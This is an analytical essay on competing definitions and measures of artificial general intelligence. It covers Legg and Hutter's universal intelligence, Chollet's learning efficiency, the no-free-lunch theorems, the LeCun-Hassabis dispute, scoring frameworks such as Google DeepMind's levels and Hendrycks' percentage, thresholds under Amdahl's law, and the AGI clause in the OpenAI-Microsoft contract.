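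The choice of reference machine, the idealized computer that runs the programs, is a more serious problem. A program's length depends on the language it is written in, so K depends on the reference machine. On a machine with the rules of chess built in, chess might take 2 bits to describe and the coin game 12. The weights would then be 1/4 for chess and 1/4,096 for coins. The chess computer would score about 0.2501 and the learner about 0.0001, reversing their ranking although neither program has changed.

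Legg and Hutter knew that K depends on the machine, but noted that switching machines adds at most a fixed number of bits, which should be small for reasonable machines. However, even ten extra bits divide an environment's weight by 1,024. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), Leike and Hutter studied AIXI, a theoretical agent that by definition gets the highest possible score on its own reference machine. They proved that a different machine could push AIXI's score arbitrarily close to the minimum and raise any computable agent's score arbitrarily close to the maximum. Such a machine gives a huge weight to an environment in which departing from one fixed course of action means zero reward forever. Leike and Hutter called the measure "entirely subjective." Their machines are contrived, but nobody has yet found a natural one that everyone should use.

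A third objection is that the measure was meant to cover everything, but its weights make it depend mostly on very simple tasks. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, yet those at or below 100 bits almost completely determine an agent's score. In the example above, winning at chess added only 0.00003 to the chess computer's total.

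Legg and Hutter's formula is still a good answer to critics who call general intelligence incoherent, because it defines a general ability without contradiction. But the definition works only after someone chooses how much each task counts. It also may not describe people well. Legg and Hutter suspected that humans might not score especially high, because much of the brain is set up to process sensory information.

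### Chollet's measure of learning

In 2019, Chollet defined intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks" (quoted in Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, 2026). His measure adjusts for what a system knows at the start, how much experience it gets, and how far the tasks differ from what it has already seen.

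Suppose two programs become equally good at a new card game, one after 20 practice games and the other after 20 million. Chollet would rate the first as far more intelligent, unless its programmers had built in the winning strategy. If a measure of intelligence ignored practice and built-in knowledge, a company could raise its program's score by training it on more data. Chollet's ARC puzzles are meant to test how efficiently a system learns tasks it has not practiced.

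Chollet's measure is better than Legg and Hutter's at handling a machine that has memorized the answers. But it also requires someone to choose the tasks. Chollet uses the range of human abilities as his reference point, and he concedes that human intelligence is general only "in a limited sense."

### What the no-free-lunch theorems prove

Some critics argue that mathematics rules out general intelligence. They cite the no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997, and related results in learning theory. If every possible problem is equally likely, all learning methods do equally well on average.

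A small example shows why. A learner sees the answers to two yes-or-no questions and has to guess the answer to a third. The three questions have eight possible sets of answers. Once the learner has seen the first two answers, two sets remain, one in which the third answer is "yes" and one in which it is "no." A learner that looks for patterns will therefore guess correctly for four of the eight sets, and so will one that always guesses "yes."

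The result depends on treating all eight sets as equally likely. In the real world, the past often helps predict the future, and a learner that uses this can beat one that ignores it on many tasks. The theorem also doesn't apply under Legg and Hutter's weights, which count simple environments more than complex ones. No-free-lunch theorems therefore show that every learner needs some assumptions about its world, but not that a learner with good assumptions must be limited to a few tasks.

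Goldfeder, LeCun and their coauthors use the theorem to dismiss definitions of AGI that cover literally every computable task. They restate it in terms of resources, saying that an agent that divides finite energy among infinitely many tasks has almost none for each. This resource argument differs from the theorem and assumes that learning one task does not help with another, but people learn arithmetic once and use it for shopping, carpentry and tax returns. Goldfeder and his coauthors acknowledge that training on several tasks at once can help if the tasks share structure, but they note that it can also hurt performance when tasks compete for the same capacity.

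In *The Relativity of AGI*, Majumdar (2026) argues that a system can be general only relative to a task distribution, meaning a list of tasks with a probability for each. On this view, "this system is AGI" is incomplete until someone specifies the tasks and their probabilities, how performance is measured, and what resources the system may use. The proof takes a system that does well at one task and badly at another. The system can qualify as AGI if the distribution contains only the first task, but not if it contains only the second.

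The proof is correct but shows less than it may seem to, because a distribution with only one task is a poor test of generality. Someone could accept the theorem and still think that some broad distributions are far more sensible than others. Still, generality does depend on the choice of distribution, and that choice decided one of the earlier verdicts on the invented system. Counting tasks by number and weighting them by value are different distributions, and on Majumdar's view Google DeepMind's definition gives no answer until someone picks one.

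Majumdar also argues that AGI is fragile, meaning that a small change in the tasks can disqualify a system. His abstract describes these changes as arbitrarily small, but his theorem requires a change larger than the failure rate the definition allows, which makes the result unsurprising. Suppose the definition allows AGI to fail at up to 5% of tasks, and a system fails at 2%. If 1% of the tasks are replaced with ones it cannot do, it fails at about 3% and still qualifies. If 6% are replaced, it fails at about 8% and no longer qualifies.

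### LeCun against Hassabis

LeCun has denied for years that general intelligence exists. *Human ≠ AGI* (2020) quotes him as saying that we can talk about rat-level, cat-level or human-level intelligence, "but not artificial general intelligence." In December 2025 he repeated the claim on a podcast, calling the concept "complete BS." He argued that people use the term to mean human-level intelligence, but that human intelligence is highly specialized and only seems general to us.

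Demis Hassabis replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, Hassabis accepted that any finite system must specialize to some degree in what it learns. But he argued that the human brain is approximately a Turing machine, an idealized computer that can carry out any step-by-step calculation. He said the brain's design could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, posted that Hassabis was right.

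LeCun's main example was chess, which he said people are bad at because they lack the memory to search through many possible sequences of moves. Goldfeder and colleagues later argued that even Magnus Carlsen, often considered the greatest player of all time, is good at chess only by human standards. Hassabis thought it more impressive that a brain evolved for hunting and gathering could invent chess, along with science and the Boeing 747.

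The chess example does little to show that people are specialized. Carlsen loses to computers because they play better, but generality is about how many tasks someone can do, not how well. A person can learn chess, bookkeeping and Portuguese, and would still be able to if machines were better at all three. The paper's example of echolocation is more relevant, because many animals use echolocation to do things that people cannot do well. Hassabis's appeal to invention likewise does little to show that people are general, since no individual invented science or could build a 747 alone.

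LeCun has a stronger argument, which he calls quasi-mathematical. About a million nerve fibers leave each eye. Just ten fibers, each either on or off, can form 1,024 patterns, and there are 2^1,024 ways to sort those patterns into two groups, a number with more than 300 digits. With a million fibers there are vastly more ways, and a brain could learn only a vanishingly small fraction of them. Goldfeder and colleagues use the same reasoning against Hassabis. They write that humans are neither universal nor general in his sense, because with limited time, memory and attention we can handle very few of all possible problems.

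This refutes the idea that people can learn anything in practice, but nearly all of those ways of sorting patterns follow no rule and would be useless, so our inability to learn them is a small loss. LeCun's standard is so high that no finite machine could meet it. Hassabis's standard, at least as he stated it on X, is too low, because an old home computer with unlimited memory could also run any learning program in principle, and nobody would call it generally intelligent. The useful question, between these two extremes, is how wide a range of tasks with some regularity a system can learn with the time and memory it actually has. People do very well by that standard, though their abilities have limits. *Human ≠ AGI* sets a higher standard, under which an agent is not AGI if another agent could learn something that it could not, and concludes that people do not qualify.

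### Superhuman adaptable intelligence

Two months after the exchange with Hassabis, LeCun and his coauthors proposed replacing AGI with superhuman adaptable intelligence (SAI), a system that can adapt to exceed humans at any task they can do and can also adapt to useful tasks they cannot do. They measure it by how quickly it learns new skills. They consider it most similar to Chollet's definition, but they object to the word "general" and to using humans as the benchmark.

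They think that the most capable systems will be specialists. Their main example is AlphaFold, which was designed only to predict the shapes of proteins. They expect that a system asked to both predict protein shapes and fold laundry would do worse than a specialist at each task, unless it developed specialized parts of its own. Some large models already send different inputs to different parts of the network, and a single machine with many specialized parts could do everything that AGI is supposed to do. The paper's case for specialization is therefore mostly about how to build capable machines, and it leaves open whether one machine could have the breadth of human abilities.

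Goldfeder and colleagues say a good definition must be feasible, consistent and assessable. They reject the one in OpenAI's Charter as impossible to assess, because evaluators would have to test AI on an ever-growing set of tasks. Their alternative, SAI, is easier to assess because a tester can give a system a few unfamiliar tasks and measure how quickly it learns them. But the tester still has to choose the tasks, and Goldfeder and colleagues do not define "utility," which decides which nonhuman tasks count, or specify how fast the learning must be. SAI therefore replaces the word "general" without resolving its main ambiguity, which is what range of tasks it covers.

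### Can thinking be separated from bodies and other people?

Most recent definitions of AGI limit it to cognitive tasks. Mitchell doubts that such tasks form a separate category. She writes that most cognitive scientists see intelligence as a complex mix of general and specialized abilities that evolved for a particular way of life, and that they would reject the idea of a single quantity that can be increased or decreased. Psychologists have found that important parts of human intelligence depend on physical and emotional experience. People also achieve their goals largely by understanding, cooperating with and learning from others.

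A nurse deciding whether a patient is getting worse uses medical knowledge, the feel of the patient's skin, and how frightened the patient seems. It is hard to say which part of this is the cognitive task. Mitchell's objection is therefore a problem for Hassabis's definition, which requires a machine to do nearly every cognitive task and so needs a list of them.

The objection is weaker as a prediction about machines. Language models have no bodies and did not grow up in families, yet they draft contracts and write software, so a machine can do at least some of the tasks that people learn through bodily and social experience without having that experience. This may be because the models learned from text written by people who did have it. Mitchell's evidence shows how humans became intelligent, but a machine could reach similar results in another way.

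### Do AI models have a g factor?

Researchers can test language models much as psychologists test people. David Ilić and Gilles Gignac did this in 2024 with 591 models and 12 tests of reasoning, knowledge, reading and mathematics. Models that did well on one test tended to do well on the others, and the scores showed a strong general factor. Larger models scored higher on this factor, although the gains diminished with size. Ilić and Gignac left open whether it reflects intelligence or only learned achievement. In 2025, Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, found a large common component in the benchmark scores of leading models. It also found a smaller second component, which it called "Claudiness" because Anthropic's Claude models were relatively good at long computer tasks and relatively weak at vision and mathematics.

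These results count against the view that AI ability is a collection of unrelated skills. But like g in people, the common factor may not be a mechanism. Among children aged five to fifteen, vocabulary and shoe size are correlated because both increase with age. Language models similarly differ in size, amount of training data and age, and a newer, larger model is usually better at most things. Many of the tests are also similar, since they are written exams. A set that included physical tasks, such as folding laundry, might produce a weaker factor.

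The uneven abilities of AI systems seem to be evidence against general intelligence being a single thing. Nguyen (2026), in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, describes models that can solve research-level mathematics problems but state that 9.11 is greater than 9.9. They can use hundreds of languages but fail on simple reversals of word order. Human understanding usually grows more smoothly, from beginner to expert. Nguyen thinks that intelligence has many aspects, including learning, planning, reasoning and efficiency, and that people disagree about current systems partly because they are judging different aspects under one name.

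A strong common factor and a jagged profile can exist together, because they come from different comparisons. The factor comes from comparing models with one another. Jaggedness comes from comparing one model's results across tasks, usually with people as the yardstick. The following scores are invented:

| | Mathematics | Translation | Reading a clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60 | 70 | 10 |
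| Model B | 75 | 80 | 20 |
| Model C | 90 | 90 | 30 |
| Average adult | 65 | 60 | 95 |

Each model scores higher than the previous one on every test, and the gains are perfectly regular, so every pair of tests correlates at 1 across the three models. One factor explains all the differences between them. Model C is still far better than the average adult at mathematics and translation and far worse at reading a clock. Correlations don't depend on whether a test is easy or hard for the whole group, so a weakness that all the models share has no effect on the factor.

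Someone who knew only the general factor could correctly predict that the next model would read clocks better than Model C. But at ten points per model, clock reading would take seven more models to reach the adult's level, long after mathematics and translation had passed that level.

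## Is there a threshold, or only a continuum?

A table of scores can describe Models A, B and C without anyone deciding whether one of them is AGI. Several groups have proposed describing real systems this way, with a level, a percentage or a profile instead of a yes or no. Their scales settle some disputes over the word, such as which humans a machine has to match. But a threshold tends to reappear somewhere on each scale, and many people want one because they expect the world to change quickly once AI crosses it.

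### Levels of AGI

Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position*, set out the "Levels of AGI," Google DeepMind's grid for grading AI systems. One side of the grid is performance, and the other is whether a system's abilities are narrow or general. Performance has six levels, which the Montreal AI Ethics Institute lists with their cut-offs:

| Level | Performance required |
|---|---|
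| 0. No AI | None |
| 1. Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults |
| 4. Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than every human |

Skilled adults are people who have the skill in question, so a translation program is compared with people who speak both languages. Each level has a narrow and a general version. In the part of the grid that *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) reproduces, *Position* rates the grammar checker Grammarly as Expert Narrow AI, and Deep Blue and the Go program AlphaGo as Virtuoso Narrow AI. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel note in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) that the general systems of about 2024 reached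 only the first level, "Emerging AGI."

The grid can end some arguments. Two people who disagree about whether a chatbot is AGI may find that both would grade it "Emerging" and that one of them reserves the word for a higher level. Morris and colleagues also grade a system's potential and ignore its deployment, so a program that could do a lawyer's work gets the same grade whether or not any law firm uses it. This keeps the grade independent of prices and regulations, but makes it a poor guide to how the system will affect the legal profession.

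The cut-offs are conventions, like the marks that separate exam grades, and nothing special happens to a machine when it passes the 90th percentile. The general column also requires a given level of performance on "most" tasks, so the invented system's grade would again depend on whether we count tasks equally or weight them by value.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also object that the grid treats generality as all or nothing, according to *Defining AI Agents* (2026). A program that could do only bookkeeping, payroll and tax returns would have to go in one column or the other. They propose five levels of generality, based on how broad a range of tasks a system has mastered. This is a sensible fix, although someone still has to decide what counts as one task.

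Aguilera Briones points out that "Competent AGI" is the level in the grid that matches most earlier conceptions of AGI. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a later Google DeepMind report, calls that level simply "AGI" and describes it as roughly the median human's performance on most cognitive tasks. Allan Dafoe and Shane Legg worked on both the 2023 paper and the later report. Genewein and colleagues think the exact threshold for AGI matters little, because intelligence lies on a continuum and superintelligence is far beyond AGI on it. Their continuum is Legg and Hutter's score, which nobody can calculate, so they use it to think about intelligence rather than to measure it.

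OpenAI has a different kind of scale. In July 2024, Bloomberg reported that the company had shown its employees five levels on the way to AI that outperforms people:

1. Chatbots, which hold conversations.
2. Reasoners, which solve basic problems as well as a person with a doctorate who has no tools.
3. Agents, which take actions for a user.
4. Innovators, which help to invent things.
5. Organizations, which do the work of a whole organization.

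OpenAI placed itself at the first level and close to the second. These levels are defined by role rather than percentile, and a system can fill a later role without filling the earlier ones. AlphaFold, for example, helps scientists make discoveries but cannot hold a conversation. The five levels are therefore easier to read as a company's product plan than as a measure of intelligence.

### A score out of 100

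Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, went further and proposed scoring AI systems with a single percentage. They define AGI as AI that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in the breadth and quality of its thinking. They base the score on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which most designers of human intelligence tests now follow. The theory puts the general factor g at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning below it, and dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) traces the score's ten domains to a list of 16 broad abilities, from which Hendrycks and colleagues dropped six physical or sensory ones, including smell and touch.

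Each domain is worth ten points, which the designers divide among smaller skills. Mathematics, for example, has two points each for arithmetic, algebra, geometry, probability and calculus. The tests of long-term memory storage include asking a system about the plot of a film it watched last weekend, or for a grocery list it heard some time ago. Hendrycks and colleagues published these results for two OpenAI models:

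| Domain (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

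The total rose by 30 points in about two years, but some domains contributed far more than others. Ten of the 30 points came from vision and hearing, where GPT-4 scored zero because it could not process images or sound. Another 13 came from reasoning and mathematics. Speed and the two kinds of long-term memory added nothing. Extending the trend in the total would give a score of 100 within a few years, even though memory storage had not improved.

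GPT-5 is no longer among the strongest models, so its 57% score no longer shows how the best models perform. Hendrycks and colleagues described the tasks but left the grading to people, so a newer score requires someone to work through the tasks again. They accept that two graders may reach different totals. Others have kept using the original numbers. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, for example, takes its scores for a frontier model from the 2025 table.

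### One profile, several totals

Hendrycks and colleagues average the ten domain scores, so high scores can make up for low ones. A system that scores 90% in every domain gets 90% overall, and so does a system with nine perfect scores and a zero. If the zero were for memory storage, the second system could not remember anything from one day to the next. Hendrycks and colleagues give this example themselves, call the overall score potentially misleading, and recommend publishing all ten domain scores with it.

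Other ways of combining the scores penalize a zero more heavily. The geometric mean of ten scores is the tenth root of their product, so a single zero makes the mean zero. The minimum is the lowest score. The last column below shows a hypothetical GPT-5 that scores 10% on memory storage and is otherwise unchanged.

| Rule | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | GPT-5 with 10% on memory storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 27% | 57% | 58% |
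| Geometric mean | 0% | 0% | 49% |
| Minimum | 0% | 0% | 10% |

A small gain in one domain thus adds one point to the average and 49 points to the geometric mean. The choice between these two rules determines whether AI in 2025 was more than halfway to AGI or had not started, and further testing of GPT-5 could not settle that question.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, argues against the average on the ground that general intelligence requires adequate ability everywhere. He proposes a compromise that combines a whole range of rules, from the ordinary average to the harmonic mean, which is even harsher on low scores than the geometric mean. Under his measure, GPT-4 gets 7% and GPT-5 gets 24%. (He used slightly earlier scores, in which GPT-5's average was 58%.)

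Fourati's result depends partly on the tiny positive number he substitutes for every zero, since a single zero would make the geometric mean zero. He reports a geometric mean of 16% for GPT-5, where the exact answer is zero. If he had chosen a number a thousand times smaller, the 16% would have fallen to about 8%, because the tenth root of 1/1,000 is about one half. He also points out that 24% is closer than 58% to GPT-5's scores on ARC-AGI-2, one of Chollet's puzzle tests, which were about 10% or 18% depending on the version of the model. But a percentage of puzzles solved is not a percentage of human ability, so the similarity could be a coincidence.

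Hendrycks and colleagues compare a mind to an engine held back by its weakest parts, which supports a score closer to the minimum of the ten abilities than to the average they use. Neither the minimum nor the average is right for every purpose. A translator's job needs perhaps four of the ten abilities, and an AI without lasting memory could do much of it. An employee who takes over a client's account for a year needs nearly all ten, and a zero on one could make the other nine scores useless.

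The weights matter as much as the rule. Hendrycks and colleagues weighted the domains equally to reward breadth, but acknowledge that other weights would be reasonable. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) starts from the same theory of human abilities but gives half the total weight to sensorimotor ability, meaning perceiving and acting with a body. A chatbot that scored 57% on the cognitive half and zero on the other would get 28.5% overall.

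Even GPT-5's zero for memory storage is open to dispute. Programmers often work around a model's lack of lasting memory by giving it the relevant history again at the start of each session. Hendrycks and colleagues call this a "contortion" that hides a weakness, and they think it fails on tasks that build on weeks of experience. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) would test the model together with its built-in tools and consider how well it keeps track of information, whatever the mechanism. A workaround that fails on long tasks would fail this test too, but if it succeeds, the zero becomes a positive number and the geometric mean rises sharply, although the underlying model has not changed.

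### The line at the top of the scale

Hendrycks and colleagues treat a score of 100% as AGI. This turns their continuous measure back into a yes-or-no test, because a system that scores 99% does not qualify. The sorites argument applies to that last percentage point as it did to the last of 10,000 tasks. The measure's designers could reply that they have stated their threshold openly, and that even a misplaced threshold is useful if everyone can see where it is.

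However, the threshold is higher than their definition suggests. They explain that 100% represents a "highly proficient" person who has mastered everything the tests cover, and that a college degree is not enough, so many well-educated adults would fall short. A deaf professor would lose most of the ten points for auditory processing, and someone who had forgotten calculus would lose two points in mathematics, but few people would conclude that either lacks general intelligence. A machine that scored 95% might likewise match a typical well-educated adult, and so meet the written definition of AGI without reaching the required score.

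In March 2026, Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a framework that gives an AI system a profile across ten faculties rather than a single total. Eight are basic: perception, generation of speech and other outputs, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowledge and control of one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these. The system takes tests of each faculty that it has not seen before, and a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education takes the same tests under the same conditions. The profile shows what share of these people the system outperforms in each faculty.

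Comparing systems with real people improves on earlier measures, which relied on a designer's guess about what an educated adult can do. But Burnell and colleagues had not yet profiled any real system. They found too few good tests of learning, attention, metacognition and social cognition, and *Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026) announced a public competition to build them.

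Burnell and colleagues do not say which profile would count as AGI, but they do say that a system that lags behind humans in even one faculty cannot match the generality of human intelligence. This is effectively a minimum requirement, and a high one if "humans" means the median person in each faculty. If the ten faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median in all of them. Human abilities are correlated, so the true share is larger. If every pair of faculties correlated at 0.5 and the scores followed a bell curve, the share would be one in eleven. About nine people in ten would still miss the standard, even though it is based on the median person.

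Any human yardstick is also difficult to use because people's abilities change. Genewein and colleagues observe that people become more capable as their tools improve, and that people who could build a superintelligence could, in a sense, perform any task it could. They therefore tie their benchmark to a fixed date, describing superintelligence as a system that reliably beats tens of thousands of well-organized experts who spend ten years on a problem with the technology of 2010. They also expect it to finish in a tenth of the time or less. This benchmark doesn't change as tools improve, but nobody could ever run the comparison.

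### Is AGI a milestone?

Scoring rules matter more if AGI's arrival will not be obvious from its effects, as Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the computer scientists behind AI Snake Oil, argued in May 2025. They contrast AGI with the first nuclear weapons. Nobody who saw the explosion could doubt that the Manhattan Project had succeeded, and the bomb affected the war almost immediately. Narayanan and Kapoor expect neither to be true of AGI, because they see no level of capability that stands out from those just below it or that changes the world by itself.

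Narayanan and Kapoor's economic argument is about diffusion, the spread of a technology through an economy. Electricity, computers and the Internet each took decades to spread, because businesses had to develop products, train workers and reorganize themselves, and governments had to change laws. Even in the Industrial Revolution, annual growth averaged less than 3%, and it was remarkable for how long it lasted. They add that steam power alone would not have given the Roman Empire an industrial revolution. A company that announces AGI will have changed little about how hospitals and factories work the next day.

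They make a similar argument about rivalry between countries. Knowledge of how to build AI spreads quickly, and in 2025 they estimated that Chinese companies were at most 6 to 12 months behind American ones. If the benefits take decades to arrive, a lead of a few months matters little. The country that puts AI to better use would gain more than the country that builds AGI first.

Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish capability, which is how well a system solves the problems it is given, from power, which is what people allow it to change in the world. A program might be capable enough to replace a medical researcher, but it cannot do the researcher's job unless society lets it run experiments on patients. A definition of AGI based on effects would be the most useful, because effects are why people care about AGI. But effects depend on laws and institutions as well as on the machine, and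 nobody can observe them in a laboratory on launch day. A definition based on test scores can be applied that day but is a poor guide to effects.

One reply is that AI may spread much faster than electricity did. Factories had to install new machinery to benefit from electric motors, whereas AI can reach anyone with an Internet connection. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the cost of running a fixed AI workload falls by a factor of at least four each year. At that rate, computing that costs $1 billion today would cost about $15,000 in eight years and less than $1,000 in ten. Narayanan and Kapoor could accept these figures, since most of the obstacles they list involve people and rules. Even with cheap computing, workers would still need training and laws would still need to change. The reply weakens their historical comparison more than their conclusion, because it gives a reason to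 expect a shorter delay but no reason to expect the delay to end at AGI.

A more serious objection is that some harms don't require diffusion. A technology raises national income only when many firms adopt it, but a single group could use AI to carry out a devastating attack. Hendrycks and colleagues list, as strategically important types of system, AI that can engineer and produce a pandemic pathogen and AI that can run a sophisticated cyber campaign against power grids or banks. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that such a system needs power as well as capability, and that companies have strong commercial reasons to supervise their AI. That may hold for most companies, but everyone else's safety would then depend on the least careful of them. The objection therefore shows that some capability thresholds matter immediately, but not that AGI is one of them. Hendrycks and colleagues say that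 their dangerous systems could arrive before or after AGI.

*AI is Not Normal Technology* replies to a longer essay by Narayanan and Kapoor on their general view of AI. It attributes the essay's popularity mainly to people's wish for it to be true, and it stresses how great the changes from superintelligent AI could be. People can wish for something that is true, so the first point does not show that the essay is wrong. The possible scale of the changes is relevant to AGI only if superintelligence would follow soon after it. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that it would but concede that they could be wrong. They write that if AI systems could improve their successors without limit, some effects might be discontinuous even while diffusion remained slow. They still deny that "AGI" is the right name for that point, because a system could meet the usual definitions while being far from able to improve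 itself, or could improve itself while being far from meeting them.

Genewein and colleagues expect far more from AI than Narayanan and Kapoor do, and think it could lead to superintelligence. But they also doubt that human-level AGI arriving would be a single transformative step. They find it more fitting to picture a series of large changes, as AI advances one area of science and technology after another. People who share this doubt can therefore hold very different views of how much AI will change.

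### When smooth progress has sudden effects

The case for a threshold is better if we stop looking for a jump in ability and look at the work that remains for people. Suppose that a process takes 100 days and that AI does half of the work 100 times faster. That half now takes half a day, but the other half still takes 50 days, so the whole process takes 50.5 days and is only about twice as fast. In general, if AI speeds up a share p of a process 100 times, the speed-up of the whole is

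1 / ((1 − p) + p/100)

The term 1 − p is the part that takes as long as before, and p/100 is the part that AI has accelerated. Computer engineers call this relationship Amdahl's law.

| Share that AI speeds up 100 times | Length of a 100-day process | Speed-up of the whole |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50.5 days | 2 times |
| 90% | 10.9 days | 9 times |
| 99% | 2 days | 50 times |
| 100% | 1 day | 100 times |

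If automated steps take almost no time, automating the first half of the work makes the process twice as fast. Going from 98 to 99 percent automated also doubles its speed, from 50 to 100 times the original. AI that took over one more percent of the work each month would therefore appear to do little for years and then transform the process within a few months. The sudden change would come from removing the last slow steps that people still had to do, while the AI kept improving at the same rate.

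The effect depends on two conditions. First, AI must be far faster than people at the parts it takes over. If it were only three times faster, automating 90% of a process would make the whole 2.5 times faster and automating all of it would make it 3 times faster, with no sudden jump near the end. Second, speed itself must matter. Each additional percent automated saves about one day out of the original 100, so for a report that a company needs only once, the last percent is worth no more than the first. But halving the length of each round of designing, testing and redesigning doubles the number of rounds in a year, which is why automated AI research is the case that worries people most.

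The sudden change also comes at a different point for each process. Suppose that repairing software takes 99 days of programming and one day of waiting for a manager's approval, while developing a drug takes three years of laboratory and desk work and seven years of trials in patients. An AI that did the programming, laboratory and desk work 100 times faster would make the software repair 50 times faster, but drug development only 1.4 times faster, because the trials would still take seven years. A better AI might not help much, since the remaining time is spent observing what happens to patients.

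People can also move a process past the point of sudden change without improving the AI. If the software company stopped requiring the manager's approval, the repair would take one day instead of two. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view that effects depend on what people allow a system to do. Their claim that the weakest sector will limit long-term growth relies on the same arithmetic, applied to a whole economy. Genewein and colleagues likewise expect tasks that still require humans to become economic bottlenecks, but they add that this will increase the pressure to automate them. Whether the whole economy ever changes as suddenly as a single process can will depend on how far those tasks are automated.

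Falling prices can also have sudden effects. If the cost of an AI workload falls fourfold each year, a job that costs $61,000 to run one year costs about $15,000 the next. A company that pays a person $30,000 for the job has no financial reason to switch in the first year but a strong one in the second. Companies that pay different wages would switch at different times, so a smooth fall in cost could cause a sudden change in one occupation but not in another.

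Thresholds in effects therefore exist for particular processes, and it makes sense to name the process. Toner recommends that people who predict a sudden change specify which milestone would cause it, such as AI as adaptable as humans or AI that no longer needs people to supply its energy and chips, and explain why. Hendrycks and colleagues similarly have a separate term, "Replacement AI," for systems that do almost all tasks, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than people. Such a system would remove the last human step from nearly every process, but it would have to meet a far more demanding standard than a perfect score on their AGI test.

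A single threshold could still be justified if many jobs need a person for the same reason, such as AI's inability to learn from month to month. An AI that gained this ability could remove the last obstacle to automation in many occupations at about the same time, and people would have good reason to treat that date as a threshold. This would only happen if the remaining obstacles were missing abilities, however. A better memory would not shorten a drug trial or give a program the authority to sign a contract.

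## Has the term worked where contracts, laws and forecasts depended on it?

A contract that depends on AGI has to define a threshold for it, whether or not the technology has one. OpenAI and Microsoft had such a contract for almost seven years. They changed its test for AGI at least twice, and in April 2026 they made their payments independent of technical progress. Lawmakers have mostly avoided the term and regulate AI models by how much computing went into training them. Forecasters still put AGI in the titles of their questions, but a list of tests usually determines the answer.

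### A board that could cut off its biggest investor

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019. OpenAI was a nonprofit that had just set up a company to raise money and capped what investors could earn from it. Its mission was to make AGI benefit everyone, which would be difficult if one shareholder held the rights to it. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, by the software developer Willison (2026), quotes the announcement of the deal, in which OpenAI said it planned to license only "some of our pre-AGI technologies." Piedmont Exedra (2026), a local news site that covered testimony by Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, reports that the first agreements gave Microsoft no interest in anything OpenAI made after AGI.

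The contract's definition of AGI became public only in May 2026, when the document was made an exhibit in Musk v. Altman. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI, accused the company in that lawsuit of abandoning its charitable mission. According to The Verge's *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed*, the contract defines AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work." OpenAI's Charter gives the same definition in the plural.

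In its public announcement of the same deal, OpenAI described AGI in terms that were not in the contract, as a system that could master a field "to the world-expert level" and master more fields than any one person. A system could meet this description without meeting the contract's, or the reverse. It might master physics, law and musical composition but leave most jobs as they were, or it might replace drivers, cashiers and clerks and do most valuable work without being a world expert in anything.

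VentureBeat reported in 2023 that OpenAI's stated position was that the six members of its nonprofit board would determine when the company had "attained AGI," and that its licenses and other commercial terms with Microsoft would not cover such a system. GeekWire, which went through more than 200 documents from the lawsuit, likewise reported that a declaration by the board would have cut Microsoft off from future models.

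This let the side that stood to gain from declaring AGI make the decision. The board could choose how to read "most economically valuable work," including whether to count physical work. It had a reason to declare AGI early whether it cared about the mission or about money, because a declaration would keep the most powerful systems out of a shareholder's hands and let OpenAI sell them without Microsoft.

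OpenAI never declared that it had achieved AGI because it depended on Microsoft. It ran on Microsoft's computers, and Microsoft had put up 85% of the capital in the new company, which, GeekWire found, gave Microsoft an effective veto over changes to OpenAI's structure. A declaration would have started a fight with the partner OpenAI most needed.

The arrangement was less strange in 2019 than it looks now. Neither company could have described the systems of 2026 well enough to write a test for them, but they could at least name someone to decide whether AGI had arrived. OpenAI had also warned investors of unusual risks. The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman*, a list of trial exhibits, includes a 2018 term sheet with a warning that it was hard to know "what role money will play in a post-AGI world." An investor who believed that warning had little reason to negotiate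 the definition of AGI.

### A profit figure added to the definition

Microsoft invested another $10 billion in January 2023, and that year it and OpenAI agreed on a second test, which press reports call "sufficient AGI." They have never published it. The news site The Information revealed it in December 2024, after seeing documents that OpenAI gave to investors. In the passage that Willison quotes, OpenAI would achieve AGI "only when" it had systems able to generate the maximum profits its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion in total. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* describes the figure as an addition to the old definition, so a system would have had to both outperform people at most valuable work and be able to earn the money.

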